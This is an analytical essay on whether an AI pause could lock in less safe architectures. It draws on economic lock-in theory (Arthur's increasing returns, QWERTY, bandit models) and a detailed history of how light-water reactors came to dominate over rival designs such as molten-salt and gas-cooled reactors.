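# Can restrictions on AI development lock in less safe architectures?

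## The claim and the theory of lock-in

An AI pause is a rule or agreement that temporarily halts some part of AI development, such as training models above a certain size. Supporters want to give safety research and regulation time to catch up. A pause is one kind of restriction, which here means any rule that stops, slows or licenses the development of a technology.

Some critics of a pause argue that if governments halt or heavily regulate AI research, they will freeze an early and poorly understood architecture in place while safer ones go unused. Most other objections concern a pause's economic cost or the rival countries that would carry on. An AI system's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the way information flows through them, as distinct from its size or its training data. Most leading models have been variants of one architecture, the transformer, which dates from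 2017. Critics who warn of lock-in usually cite the nuclear reactor as a precedent.

Economists have a name for this kind of persistence. Lock-in is a state in which one design stays dominant because it is already dominant, even if another would serve better. Applied to a restriction, the argument is a chain of five premises:

1. An early design is already in wide use when the restriction begins. This is the incumbent design.
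2. The restriction stops the designs that might succeed it.
3. The incumbent design itself stays in use.
4. Without the restriction, a safer design would have replaced it.
5. The loss outlasts the restriction, so that the incumbent keeps its place even after the rule has gone.

The lock-in argument fails if any of its five premises is false. A government may impose restrictions before any design has become dominant, or it may leave research on alternatives open. Without restrictions, the market might have kept the incumbent design anyway, or replaced it with one that was no safer. Successors may still arrive late, in which case the restrictions would only have delayed them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full argument only about a one-in-three chance of being right.

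Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011 shows how easily people can confuse the separate steps in the lock-in argument. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on how a temporary halt to AI could become permanent, cites the moratorium as a warning. The government meant it to last three months, but it became part of a plan to phase out every nuclear plant in the country. This is a good reason to doubt the end date on a pause, but a poor example of lock-in, because Germany gave up its existing reactors as well as whatever might have replaced them.

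In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht fears that a pause would preserve too little of the current situation, whereas some other opponents fear that it would preserve too much. Leicht likes the current conditions for AI policy, with development tied to large, traceable data centres and led by competing private companies in democracies, and does not want to "reshuffle the deck". If the United States alone halted development, Leicht expects that money and talent would regroup elsewhere and restart the same work under worse stewardship. This argument concerns the structure of the industry more than the architecture of its models, but it is hard to hold both fears strongly at once.

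### Increasing returns

The theory behind the lock-in claim starts from increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes better or cheaper for the next user the more it is used. Manufacturers learn from experience, and each new railway line built to a shared gauge makes that gauge more useful to the other lines. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) models competition between two such technologies. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose one. Nobody owns or promotes either technology, and a buyer's payoff depends only on how many earlier buyers made the same choice.

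In one of Arthur's examples, design A is worth 10 to a new adopter, plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A. Design B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adoption of B. After thirty adoptions each, both are worth 13, and beyond that point B is better. After a hundred, B would be worth 34 and A 20. But the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, and the gap grows with each adoption, so nobody ever chooses B. A hundred adopters who all choose A get a total of 1,495, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

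Suppose a government halts adoption after thirty buyers have taken A. The next buyer would get 13 from A and 4 from B. The halt keeps this gap at 9, whereas it would have reached 12 by the sixtieth buyer if adoption had continued. Anyone who wanted to rescue B would have to subsidize each new buyer by the difference until B had enough users to match A without help, and the total subsidy needed rises faster than the gap.

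| Adoptions of A so far | A pays the next buyer | B pays its first buyer | Gap | Total subsidy needed for B to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 63 |
| 30 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 139.5 |
| 60 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 246 |

So a plain halt to adoption does not cause the lock-in in this example. The trouble began with the first purchase, and the halt stops it from getting worse. Much depends on what happens to B in the meantime. If research during the halt lifted B's starting payoff above 13, the next buyer would choose it. A ban on that research leaves B at 4, and when the ban ends A picks up where it left off. (There is a complication. Arthur's payoffs rise with use, and laboratory work may be a weak substitute for use where the important lessons come from running a technology at scale.)

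Timing matters in Arthur's better-known version, which has two kinds of buyer. Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces figures in which half the buyers initially get 10 from A and 8 from B, the other half get the reverse, and each earlier adoption of a design adds 0.1 to its value. The buyers arrive in random order, so A's lead over B rises and falls like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses. Once A leads by more than 20, it is worth more even to buyers who initially preferred B, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same can happen in B's favour, and nobody can tell in advance which design will win. On average, it takes about 440 buyers for either design to build a lead that large.

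Suppose a rule bars B but leaves A on sale early in this race, when the two designs are level. After twenty-one buyers, A is locked in, and repealing the rule will make no difference. If the rule had barred both designs, they would still be level when it was repealed.

This difference matters for the argument against a pause because two of the argument's premises are in tension. The first is that a safer design would have displaced the incumbent in a free market, which means the incumbent's advantage cannot have been very strong. The second is that the incumbent keeps its place after the restriction ends, so its advantage must by then be strong. These can both be true if the restriction created that strength by keeping the new design out while people continued to adopt the old one. In Arthur's model, a halt that applies to both designs does not have this effect.

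In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) argued that small taxes or subsidies cannot shift a market that has already locked in, and that under increasing returns "timing becomes all-important". A central authority could pay for adoption and exploration along promising but less popular paths. Arthur was not optimistic about that either, because it is hard to know which paths will prove worthwhile and expensive to explore many of them.

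### The typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard made the theory famous. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would clash less often. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and makers of typewriters with other mechanisms soon offered a more sensible layout, the "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

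David attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Three conditions then worked together. First, machine and typist had to match, which David called technical interrelatedness. Second, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, because offices bought the machines that typists knew and typists learned the machines that offices had. Third, the investment in skill was hard to reverse. Manufacturers could switch keyboards cheaply but trained typists could not, so it was cheaper to adapt the machines to the typists.

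These conditions are useful for identifying what resists change in other technologies. In David's account, it was the typists' memory of the keyboard layout. The hardware had become easy to alter, so a restriction on typewriter designs would have made little difference.

### Designs that nobody tries

Increasing returns are one way for a worse design to stay dominant. Robin Cowan, an economist who also studied how one type of reactor came to dominate, described another in *Tortoises and Hares* (1991). Cowan started from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in probability theory. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Coins spent on a promising machine can't be used to learn about the others.

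Suppose design A reliably yields a benefit of 6 per round, while design B, which nobody has tried, is equally likely to yield 8 or 2, and a single trial would settle which. B is worth 5 on average, so a person choosing for one round takes A, and so does the next person, who knows no more than the first. Over three rounds, however, it is better to try B once and then keep whichever design yields more. That gives an average total of 5 + 7 + 7 = 19, against 18 for using A throughout, and the advantage grows with every further round. Separate buyers still have little reason to try B, since whoever does so bears the whole risk while everyone shares the knowledge. Even a buyer who plans over many rounds can miss a good design if trials are noisy, because the design can fail its first few trials and never get another.

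In Cowan's model the two mechanisms reinforce each other, because each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about it. A restriction that forbids trials of an unfamiliar design can therefore contribute to lock-in even if it doesn't change the number of users. A rule that limits deployment but allows experiments may contribute very little.

The bandit model also reveals a weakness in the premise that a safer design would have won. The merit of a technology depends partly on how much work people have put into it, which depends on the path they took. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis give the example of the electric car in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. If manufacturers had built electric cars since 1900, batteries might have improved so much that petrol engines would look inferior. Nobody can confirm or refute this, because it depends on what people would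 have learned from research they never did. An AI architecture that exists only in small prototypes is in much the same position. Its defenders may be right that it would have been safer, but they need evidence from the prototypes, because the incumbent's known faults don't show that the alternative is safer.

### How often does harmful lock-in happen?

Liebowitz and Margolis are the theory's most persistent critics. Their main complaint is that economists use one term, path dependence, for three different situations. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time, or a change would cost more than it is worth. In the third, someone could have recognised a better outcome and brought it about at a worthwhile cost, but it still did not happen. They consider only the third, which they call "third-degree"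 path dependence, a failure. Writing in 1995, they found no convincing documentation of a market that sustained such an error.

People may regret their first choice of technology and still be right to stick with it. On Arthur's numbers, once thirty people have adopted A, switching to B raises the combined payoff only if more than 91 further buyers will follow. With fewer, the early losses on B outweigh the later gains.

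Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that buyers and sellers will act to prevent a large loss that can be remedied. If somebody owns B, that owner can sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later, and a better technology can support a deeper discount. A large firm can adopt B on its own. Buyers who expect many others to follow can take that into account when they choose. Liebowitz and Margolis's favourite example is the video recorder. Sony put its Betamax on sale in 1975, two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, but VHS tapes ran longer, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS, so Beta had lost the market despite its early lead and increasing returns.

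Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the QWERTY example. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of their training within ten days. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, the keyboard's inventor, supervised the Navy study, and they call it rigged. In the ergonomic studies they prefer, Dvorak's advantage was 2 to 6 percent at most. But Puffert observes that they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY became dominant, which was that independent typing schools taught only that layout. QWERTY is therefore a decent example of a design that lasted because it was adopted early, though the evidence that keeping it was costly is weak.

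David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the critics argue in a circle when they infer that a keyboard must be nearly optimal because no firm has found it profitable to replace it. The inference assumes that markets correct their failures, which is the point at issue. David also asked why only one side should bear the burden of proof. If nobody has shown that the present outcome is close to the best, sceptics owe evidence that the gap is small. Puffert replies less combatively that in the cases that interest economic historians, people usually could not foresee the payoffs, so no remedy was available to them. Liebowitz and Margolis would class such cases as honest mistakes, but they may still be worth understanding for a historian or for someone living with the result.

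The evidence about markets favors the critics. Harmful lock-in is possible, but proponents of the theory have had trouble producing clear examples. The critique is much weaker when applied to restrictions, because all the remedies it describes are actions by private parties, such as discounting the better design or adopting it alone, and a law against new designs forbids those actions. Liebowitz and Margolis concede something close to this. They are "less sanguine" about escape from lock-in "where law evolves from law", since a legal system built on precedent makes fewer sudden changes than markets do. But they also cite a counterexample from Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein, who found that in American state laws for limited liability companies, the first version of a provision did not tend to become the standard one.

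The benefit of a faster keyboard goes to the typist or the employer, but much of the benefit of a safer reactor or AI system goes to bystanders, whom its owner cannot easily charge. Markets can therefore be slower to adopt safer machines than better video recorders. This weakens the critics' case that markets correct themselves. It also weakens the case against a pause, which assumes that developers left to themselves would have moved to the safer design.

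### Four routes to persistence

Market entrenchment, the process Arthur and David describe, can happen without any legal restriction. Users, suppliers and skills accumulate around one design until a rival has to overcome that accumulated support as well as compete with the design itself. A restriction worsens entrenchment when adoption of the incumbent continues and adoption of rivals does not. The effect can outlast the restriction because the users and skills remain after repeal.

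A regulator can also write its rules around the incumbent design. An agency that has licensed one design for years knows how it fails, and the agency's tests and required parts reflect this knowledge. Even if no statute bans a different design, its maker must meet requirements that make no sense for it or persuade the agency to draft new ones at the maker's expense. The remark about law evolving from law applies most strongly here, since each revision starts from the existing text. Rules that specify a result, such as a maximum accident rate, disadvantage new designs less than rules that specify a component.

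Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from rules that apply to new designs. Strict rules often need such an exemption to pass. The exemption makes the old design cheaper relative to its replacement, even if the replacement is safer and the legislators' purpose was safety. This effect normally ends when the equipment wears out, which is why Puffert calls persistence through durable equipment the most trivial form of path dependence. But software does not wear out, and owners who would lose the exemption by replacing a machine have a reason to keep repairing it.

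Restrictions can also remove the ability to test. An untried design needs permission for a trial, a place to hold it and people who know how to run it. Without these, the design remains undeveloped, for the reasons Cowan's bandit model explains. Nora Belrose similarly argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would deprive safety researchers of newer models on which to test their ideas. Permission can be restored in a day, but test sites and experienced teams take years to rebuild, so this loss may outlast the rule that caused it. In the meantime, cautious engineers have good reason to stay with the design they were able to test.

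The four routes overlap in practice. For instance, a grandfathered plant keeps its suppliers in business and its operators in training, which adds to market entrenchment. Each route still requires different evidence, because a large market share for an old design is consistent with all four, and also with the design being good.

### Harm from what is already in use

A restriction has a further drawback that does not depend on lock-in. In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, David Manheim criticises the assumption that society would stop changing if a technology did. He takes the term "safe stasis fallacy" and his leading example from Lewis Anslow. Campaigners against nuclear power did not set out to promote coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so where they delayed reactors, the result was more coal use and more environmental damage.

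Manheim applies the same reasoning to AI, where halting development would not end the harm from systems already deployed. If all progress stopped today, people could still use existing systems to produce disinformation, and firms would keep finding new ways to automate work with them. A halt to development does not necessarily stop adoption, so in Arthur's example the thirty-first and sixtieth buyers may still be free to choose design A.

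None of this settles whether a pause is wise. Manheim describes a trade-off between two sets of risks and leaves open whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or stop. A commenter on the post who had worked in regulation in both industries drew a different lesson, that public opposition to nuclear power had led to the strict oversight that made it so safe. Both observations can be true, because opposition may have made each reactor safer while also keeping coal plants burning. A count of reactor accidents would reflect only the first effect.

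## How light-water reactors came to dominate

Every power reactor now running in the United States is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as both the coolant, which carries heat away from the core, and the moderator, which slows neutrons. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and slow neutrons do this more readily than fast ones. Light-water reactors come in two kinds. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and this water heats a second loop where steam forms. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

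The best-known account, Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), describes light water as a design that many considered inferior and that prevailed because the US Navy adopted it early and spent heavily on it for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for a civilian market, light water was too far ahead. If Cowan is right, reactors are an example of lock-in, but a restriction caused it only if some rule held back the rival designs while light water took over.

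### An open field

A reactor designer chooses a fuel, a coolant and a moderator. Five forms of fuel, five coolants and four moderators would give a hundred combinations. According to Cowan, about a hundred types of reactor seemed "not obviously impractical" in 1955, and engineers were still seriously considering about twelve of them in 1958.

Cost estimates did little to show which reactor design would be cheapest. Cowan cites a 1954 summary by Theodore Stern, which estimated that a boiling-water reactor would produce electricity at 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 6.5, and a pressurized-water reactor at 6.8. A fast breeder has no moderator and makes more plutonium than it consumes. A sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor had the highest estimate, at 10.3, but Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might lie within the margin of uncertainty. Three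 years later, engineers were still debating in the trade journal *Nucleonics* whether reactors should run on natural or enriched uranium. A vice-president of Atomic Energy of Canada defended natural uranium, and a representative of Westinghouse, which was building light-water reactors, defended enriched.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, ranked the five reactor designs in its development plan by long-term economic promise. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, the AEC ranked the homogeneous reactor, whose fuel is dissolved in a liquid, first and the pressurized-water reactor last.

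Early nuclear development was restricted, but not in the way that critics of a pause have in mind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret by default, barred patents and gave the government a monopoly on fissile material. Until Congress loosened these rules in 1954, private firms could not freely try their own designs, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its military customers decided which to pursue. But the AEC experimented widely. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, lists 24 experimental power reactors that started up between 1951 and 1969. Ten used light water, and the others included reactors that used sodium, heavy water, helium, organic liquids and molten salt.

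### From submarines to Shippingport

The Navy was the first serious customer. A diesel submarine has to stay near the surface or come up often because its engine needs air, while a nuclear one can stay submerged for weeks. Physicists wanted more time to compare designs, but Captain Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's reactor programme, wanted a working boat as soon as possible. He settled on light water before the other studies were complete.

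A pressurized-water reactor was a sensible choice for a submarine. Its core is compact, and naval engineers already knew how to handle hot water under pressure. Liquid sodium reacts violently with water, which is a drawback at sea. The Navy did try a sodium reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but it had problems and was replaced with a pressurized-water one. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, judges that the sodium reactor had better characteristics on paper but was less reliable. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, the Navy's main reactor contractors, had gained years of experience at public expense.

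Reactors moved from ships to power stations because of the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American officials began to worry that it might be first with civilian nuclear power. According to Cowan's history, the National Security Council, which advises the president, pressed for a civilian reactor quickly. The fastest way to get one was to adapt a reactor that was already partly built.

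Rickover had been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier. In 1953 the Council cut the project as not essential to national security. Minutes published by the State Department record the AEC's request to continue it without its military side, as a pilot plant that would keep the work going until private companies were willing to pay for it. When the AEC announced the revived project later that year, TIME reported Commissioner Thomas Murray's argument that the country needed success in atomic power to keep its lead in peace as well as in war. Rickover was to run the project and Westinghouse was to build the plant.

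Cowan writes that the AEC wanted more research before building and lost the argument. That doesn't fully match the minutes, in which the AEC itself makes the request. Perhaps the agency's scientists preferred to wait while its leaders feared losing the initiative. Urgency was still official policy in March 1955, when the Council agreed that atomic power should advance as rapidly as U.S. interests dictated, with private money where possible.

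The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957, with a capacity of 60 megawatts. Rickover had offered it as a fallback, a way to keep learning about large naval reactors until the Navy revived the carrier. So the first full-scale civilian power plant in the United States used a pressurized-water reactor because the Navy had wanted one for a ship, although the AEC had ranked that design last for producing cheap electricity. In *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, a RAND Corporation paper, Allen (1976) concluded from this period that distortion is inevitable when governments use a high technology for national prestige.

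### Subsidies abroad and discounts at home

Six European countries founded Euratom, a joint atomic energy agency, in 1957. The only reactor technology its members had developed themselves was French. It used graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant, and the French hoped Euratom would spread it across the continent. But the United States offered subsidies only for reactor types that had been tested in the United States. Cowan notes that this greatly helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

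Neither American nor European buyers had much operating experience with light water, so each then treated the other's guess as evidence. American utilities took European interest as a sign of the design's quality, especially when Europeans were willing to give up their own gas-cooled design for it. Europeans drew the same conclusion from the rush of orders in America. France itself switched to light water in 1969.

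American utilities hesitated at first because they could not insure against a major accident, and General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress they would not sell commercial reactors without protection from liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the damages the industry would have to pay. According to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, state regulation also protected utilities. They could add the cost of a plant to their rate base, the investment on which regulators let them earn a return from customers, so customers carried much of the risk of an experimental technology. A cap on liability weakens an owner's reason to pay more for a safer design, and the Act passed just as light water was becoming available, though neither measure favoured light water by name.

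Price was still an obstacle. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) reports that the last two light-water plants to receive government assistance cost their owners around $180 per kilowatt of capacity, even after the subsidy. A coal plant cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. At that price, and with cheaper fuel, it was a better buy than a coal plant at that site.

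The contract was of a kind known as turnkey. The manufacturer designed, built and licensed the plant for a fixed price and handed it over ready to run. Utilities bought 13 reactors on these terms from General Electric and Westinghouse before the two companies stopped offering them in mid-1966. (Gillespie and colleagues count 14, because they include a contract with a price cap in place of a fixed price.) Montgomery and Quirk compare the reported price of the 13 with later estimates of what they cost to build:

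| Manufacturer | Reactors | Price to utilities | Estimated cost | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 7 | $773 million | $1,381 million | $608 million |
| Westinghouse | 6 | $478 million | $949 million | $471 million |
| Total | 13 | $1,251 million | $2,330 million | $1,079 million |

They call these loss figures educated guesses at best, though letters from executives at the two companies also suggest a total near $1 billion.

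Many historians describe the contracts as a loss leader, with the companies deliberately accepting losses to win the market. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the companies expected losses this large. Labour costs and licensing expenses rose sharply only after 1966, when the offer had already closed, and the manufacturers could predict this no better than their customers could. Montgomery and Quirk suggest that the companies were in effect paying for demonstration plants to prove that large reactors worked.

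The effect on rival designs was much the same whatever the motive. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for lock-in is a discount for the first buyers, and some smaller manufacturers did offer fixed prices, including General Atomics, which was developing a helium-cooled reactor. But the two richest companies were already committed to light water, and Gillespie and colleagues conclude that they could bear losses that would have driven others out. The ability to offer discounts was tied to size and naval contracts, and had little to do with a reactor's merits.

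American utilities ordered no reactors in 1964, 7 in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and most of those ordered from late 1966 onwards had no fixed price. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek entered service in late 1969. The industry was also ordering reactors much larger than those it had experience running. In 1968, Cowan notes, the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average capacity of the reactors ordered that year was 926 megawatts.

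### One demonstration plant each

Cowan's history leaves open the possibility that light water won because it worked. Gillespie and colleagues argue for something close to this. Beginning in 1955, the AEC invited utilities to build demonstration plants with government help, and light-water designs proved the most economical and reliable. The AEC then concentrated on them. Five other designs reached the stage of a completed plant, and their record was poor:

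| Design | Plant and year of completion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium coolant, graphite moderator | Hallam, 1962 | Equipment failed, and the AEC dropped the design in 1964 |
| Organic liquid as coolant and moderator | Piqua, 1963 | Start-up came about two years late, and the AEC ended support the same year |
| Fast breeder with sodium coolant | Fermi 1, 1963 | Part of the core melted in 1966, and the plant never entered commercial service |
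| Heavy water | Carolinas-Virginia, 1963 | Delays and operating problems |
| Helium coolant, graphite moderator | Peach Bottom, 1967 | It opened more than three years after the Oyster Creek order |

This is good evidence that no rival was ready for sale in 1963, but weaker evidence about which design was best, because each rival in the table got one plant while light water got eight. The eight include the Dresden plant in Illinois, whose owners left the programme and paid for it themselves. One of them, Pathfinder in South Dakota, also failed to reach commercial operation, because its system for superheating steam proved too difficult. That did no lasting harm to light water, which had seven other plants and the Navy's support, whereas Hallam's failure ended its design. Cowan's bandit model from the previous section predicts that a good option may never be tried again if it fails its first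 trial.

Learning added to light water's advantage. Cowan cites an estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing a first nuclear plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and that a second plant lowered it by another 4 percent. On those figures, a new design with the same starting cost would be about 18 percent more expensive than one with two plants already built. But such savings are hard to see in what utilities paid. In real terms, construction costs per kilowatt more than quadrupled between reactors begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75, as designs changed, projects grew and delays lengthened. If experience was making light water cheaper, other factors outweighed the savings. By then, light water's lead rested more on confidence and committed orders than on falling costs.

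### Haste before regulation

Strict safety regulation came after the choice of light-water reactors. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, writes that AEC commissioners approved no safety regulations for power reactors until 1971 so as not to constrain licensing, and that plants got their licences after "rather skimpy" reviews (Gilinsky, 2024). Utilities ordered all but two of the 94 reactors now operating in the United States before 1974.

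Montgomery and Quirk's figures show how quickly a utility could get permission to build during the boom:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Average wait for a construction permit, by year of application |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 7.5 months |
| 1966 | 21 | 11.9 months |
| 1967 | 31 | 13.5 months |
| 1968 | 16 | 27.2 months |
| 1969 | 8 | 23.5 months |
| 1970 | 15 | 38.4 months |

The long waits began only after the two busiest years. Montgomery and Quirk attribute much of the early delay to the boom itself, which brought the AEC's reviewers more applications than they could handle. Public opponents became the main source of added cost only after 1970.

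Light-water reactors came to dominate mainly because of a hurried naval programme, rivalry with the Soviet Union, subsidies tied to American designs and two manufacturers selling below cost, not because of restrictions on new designs. Later rules may still have kept them dominant. If reactors offer a precedent for selecting a poor design, it counts at least as much against racing to develop AI as against restricting it. A hurried programme tends to pick the most developed design, which in 1953 was a ship's reactor.

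Some engineers at the time saw the danger of haste. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in the 1950s, Christopher Hinton, who ran Britain's reactor construction, recalled that a high-pressure boiler of Richard Trevithick's, an early steam engineer, had exploded and killed several men. Hinton said the explosion set back the steam engine by many years.

A pause with a military exemption could have produced a stronger lock-in than no pause at all. If the government had halted civilian reactors from 1953 to 1960 but let the Navy continue, light water would still have had 13 ships, trained crews and experienced suppliers by the end of that period, and the other designs would have been less developed than they actually were. To help the other designs, the government would have had to slow orders for large plants and keep paying for experiments.

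Canada is the closest comparison. It had no bomb programme to protect and faced less pressure to be first, and Cowan contrasts its slower approach with the American one. Canadian engineers developed the Candu reactor, which uses heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Heavy water absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium. In 1957, the engineers stopped work on their first demonstration plant and redesigned it, replacing the single large pressure vessel with many separate tubes. The plant started up in 1962 with a capacity of about 20 megawatts, and the first large units followed in 1971.

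The difference had other causes besides patience. Canada had worked on heavy water since the war, lacked a plant for enriching uranium and could not easily make huge steel vessels, so light water would have been a poor fit in any case. Ontario's utility also committed to large Candu plants before the medium-sized one had run. Canada shows that a country could develop a commercially successful reactor by another route, but it is hard to say how much the slower pace contributed.

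### Was light water less safe?

The lock-in argument requires that the chosen design be less safe than one that would otherwise have replaced it, not just that it was chosen hastily.

The main danger in any reactor is heat. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the products of fission keep decaying, and at the moment of shutdown they still give off 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power, enough to melt the fuel if nothing removes the heat.

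Cowan had reasons to think that light water handles this problem badly. First, a pressurized-water core produces about 100 kilowatts of heat per litre, against roughly 3 in Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor, which also has a large mass of graphite to absorb heat. Without cooling, the pressurized-water core can overheat in minutes, while operators of the gas-cooled reactor have hours to respond. Second, a pressurized-water reactor holds its water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure in a single steel vessel. If the vessel burst, emergency pumps might be unable to keep the core covered. A Candu reactor holds its pressurized coolant in hundreds of separate tubes, so the failure of one is less serious. Third, when a large pipe breaks in a light-water reactor, the hot water flashes into steam and escapes. A gas coolant cannot boil away, and some of it remains in the core even after the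 pressure is lost.

These points are sound, but they omit one of light water's advantages. In a light-water reactor, the water is both coolant and moderator, so losing it stops the chain reaction. In a Candu, the two are separate, and losing coolant speeds up the reaction at first, so the reactor depends on fast shutdown systems to stop it.

Cowan admitted that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defined the superior technology as the one that would yield the greatest net benefit if it survived, and nobody can observe that benefit for a design that lost. His performance evidence also had little to do with accidents. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had run more reliably than light-water ones, though light water looked better when he compared averages by country. Lindberg, who agrees that factors outside engineering drove the choice, criticises light water for using fuel inefficiently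 and handling waste poorly, faults a reactor can have without being especially dangerous.

The alternatives also had problems. Fuel melted in a gas-cooled reactor at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and in a neighbouring reactor in 1980. Britain ordered its first commercial advanced gas-cooled station, Dungeness B, in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. In Colorado, the helium-cooled Fort St. Vrain plant repeatedly leaked water into its core and ran only a small fraction of the time. None of these problems killed members of the public. Cowan notes that the British design became one of the most reliable from the mid-1980s, but that improvement took two decades and a government willing to persist, which Hallam never had.

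The case for sodium-cooled reactors is weaker. Sodium cools well at low pressure, but it burns in air and reacts with water. The core of the first experimental breeder melted in 1955, and fuel melted in a sodium-cooled experiment in California in 1959. The AEC's safety advisers recommended further research on a second experimental breeder before anyone built a commercial-scale one. The AEC signed a contract for Fermi 1 anyway, and part of that reactor's core later melted too. The haste that favoured light water also pushed a more troubled design into service too early. If the Navy had persisted with sodium after the *Seawolf*, the United States might have locked in a worse design.

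### Molten salt and Alvin Weinberg

People who regret the choice of light water often name the molten-salt reactor as the missed alternative. In the usual design, the fuel is dissolved in a fluoride salt that circulates through the core. The salt stays liquid at high temperature without high pressure, so there is no steam to burst the system. If the salt overheats, a frozen plug melts and the fuel drains into tanks where it cools by itself. *Technology lock-in accidents*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, calls light water's dominance unfortunate because it blocked this safer and cheaper alternative, and treats the engineering problems of the salt as easy to solve.

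The evidence comes mainly from the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 1965 to 1969. The laboratory had first developed the molten-salt idea to power an aircraft. The experimental reactor produced about 7 megawatts of heat and no electricity. It ran well for long periods, showing that the basic idea worked, and in 1968 it became the first reactor to operate on uranium-233, a fuel made from thorium.

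The experiment also revealed problems that a commercial plant would have had to solve. Tellurium, a product of splitting uranium, caused small cracks in the nickel alloy that held the salt. The reactor also produced tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that passes through hot metal. After shutdown, the laboratory left the salt in its tanks, and in 1994 workers discovered that uranium had escaped from it as a gas and collected in pipes and a filter elsewhere in the building. The clean-up was long and expensive. Comparisons based on steam leave out these hazards, though the hazards don't show that a molten-salt reactor would be less safe than a light-water one. Nobody has run a molten-salt reactor commercially for long enough to measure its accident rate.

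The molten-salt experiment ended in December 1969, the same month Oyster Creek entered commercial service, so its results came too late to influence the ordering boom. The AEC closed it because it wanted the money for the sodium-cooled fast breeder, not because of a safety rule. It hoped the breeder would take over US electricity generation from about 1980, and it cancelled the rest of the molten-salt programme a few years later. The immediate competitor for funds was therefore another alternative to light water, and the breeder programme itself later collapsed because it made no economic sense.

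Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge, had helped invent the pressurized-water reactor and was the molten-salt reactor's chief advocate. His worry about light-water reactors was largely about their size. If the core of a small reactor melted, the concrete and steel building around it could probably contain it. In a 1,000-megawatt plant, the molten fuel might be hot enough to break through, and public safety would then depend on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale. When the AEC held hearings on those systems in 1972, some Oak Ridge engineers questioned its assurances. Weinberg later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who supported the breeder reactor, told him that if he was so concerned about safety, perhaps it was time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post as director in 1973.

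This is the best evidence that the industry overlooked a safety problem in its chosen design. But the design had been reasonable for a submarine-sized reactor, and the danger grew when utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any that had run. Weinberg still saw promise in light water. In a 1980s study, he and his colleagues judged that the reactors then operating had become much safer since the accident at Three Mile Island. The two most promising designs they found for an inherently safe reactor were a Swedish pressurized-water reactor and a gas-cooled reactor.

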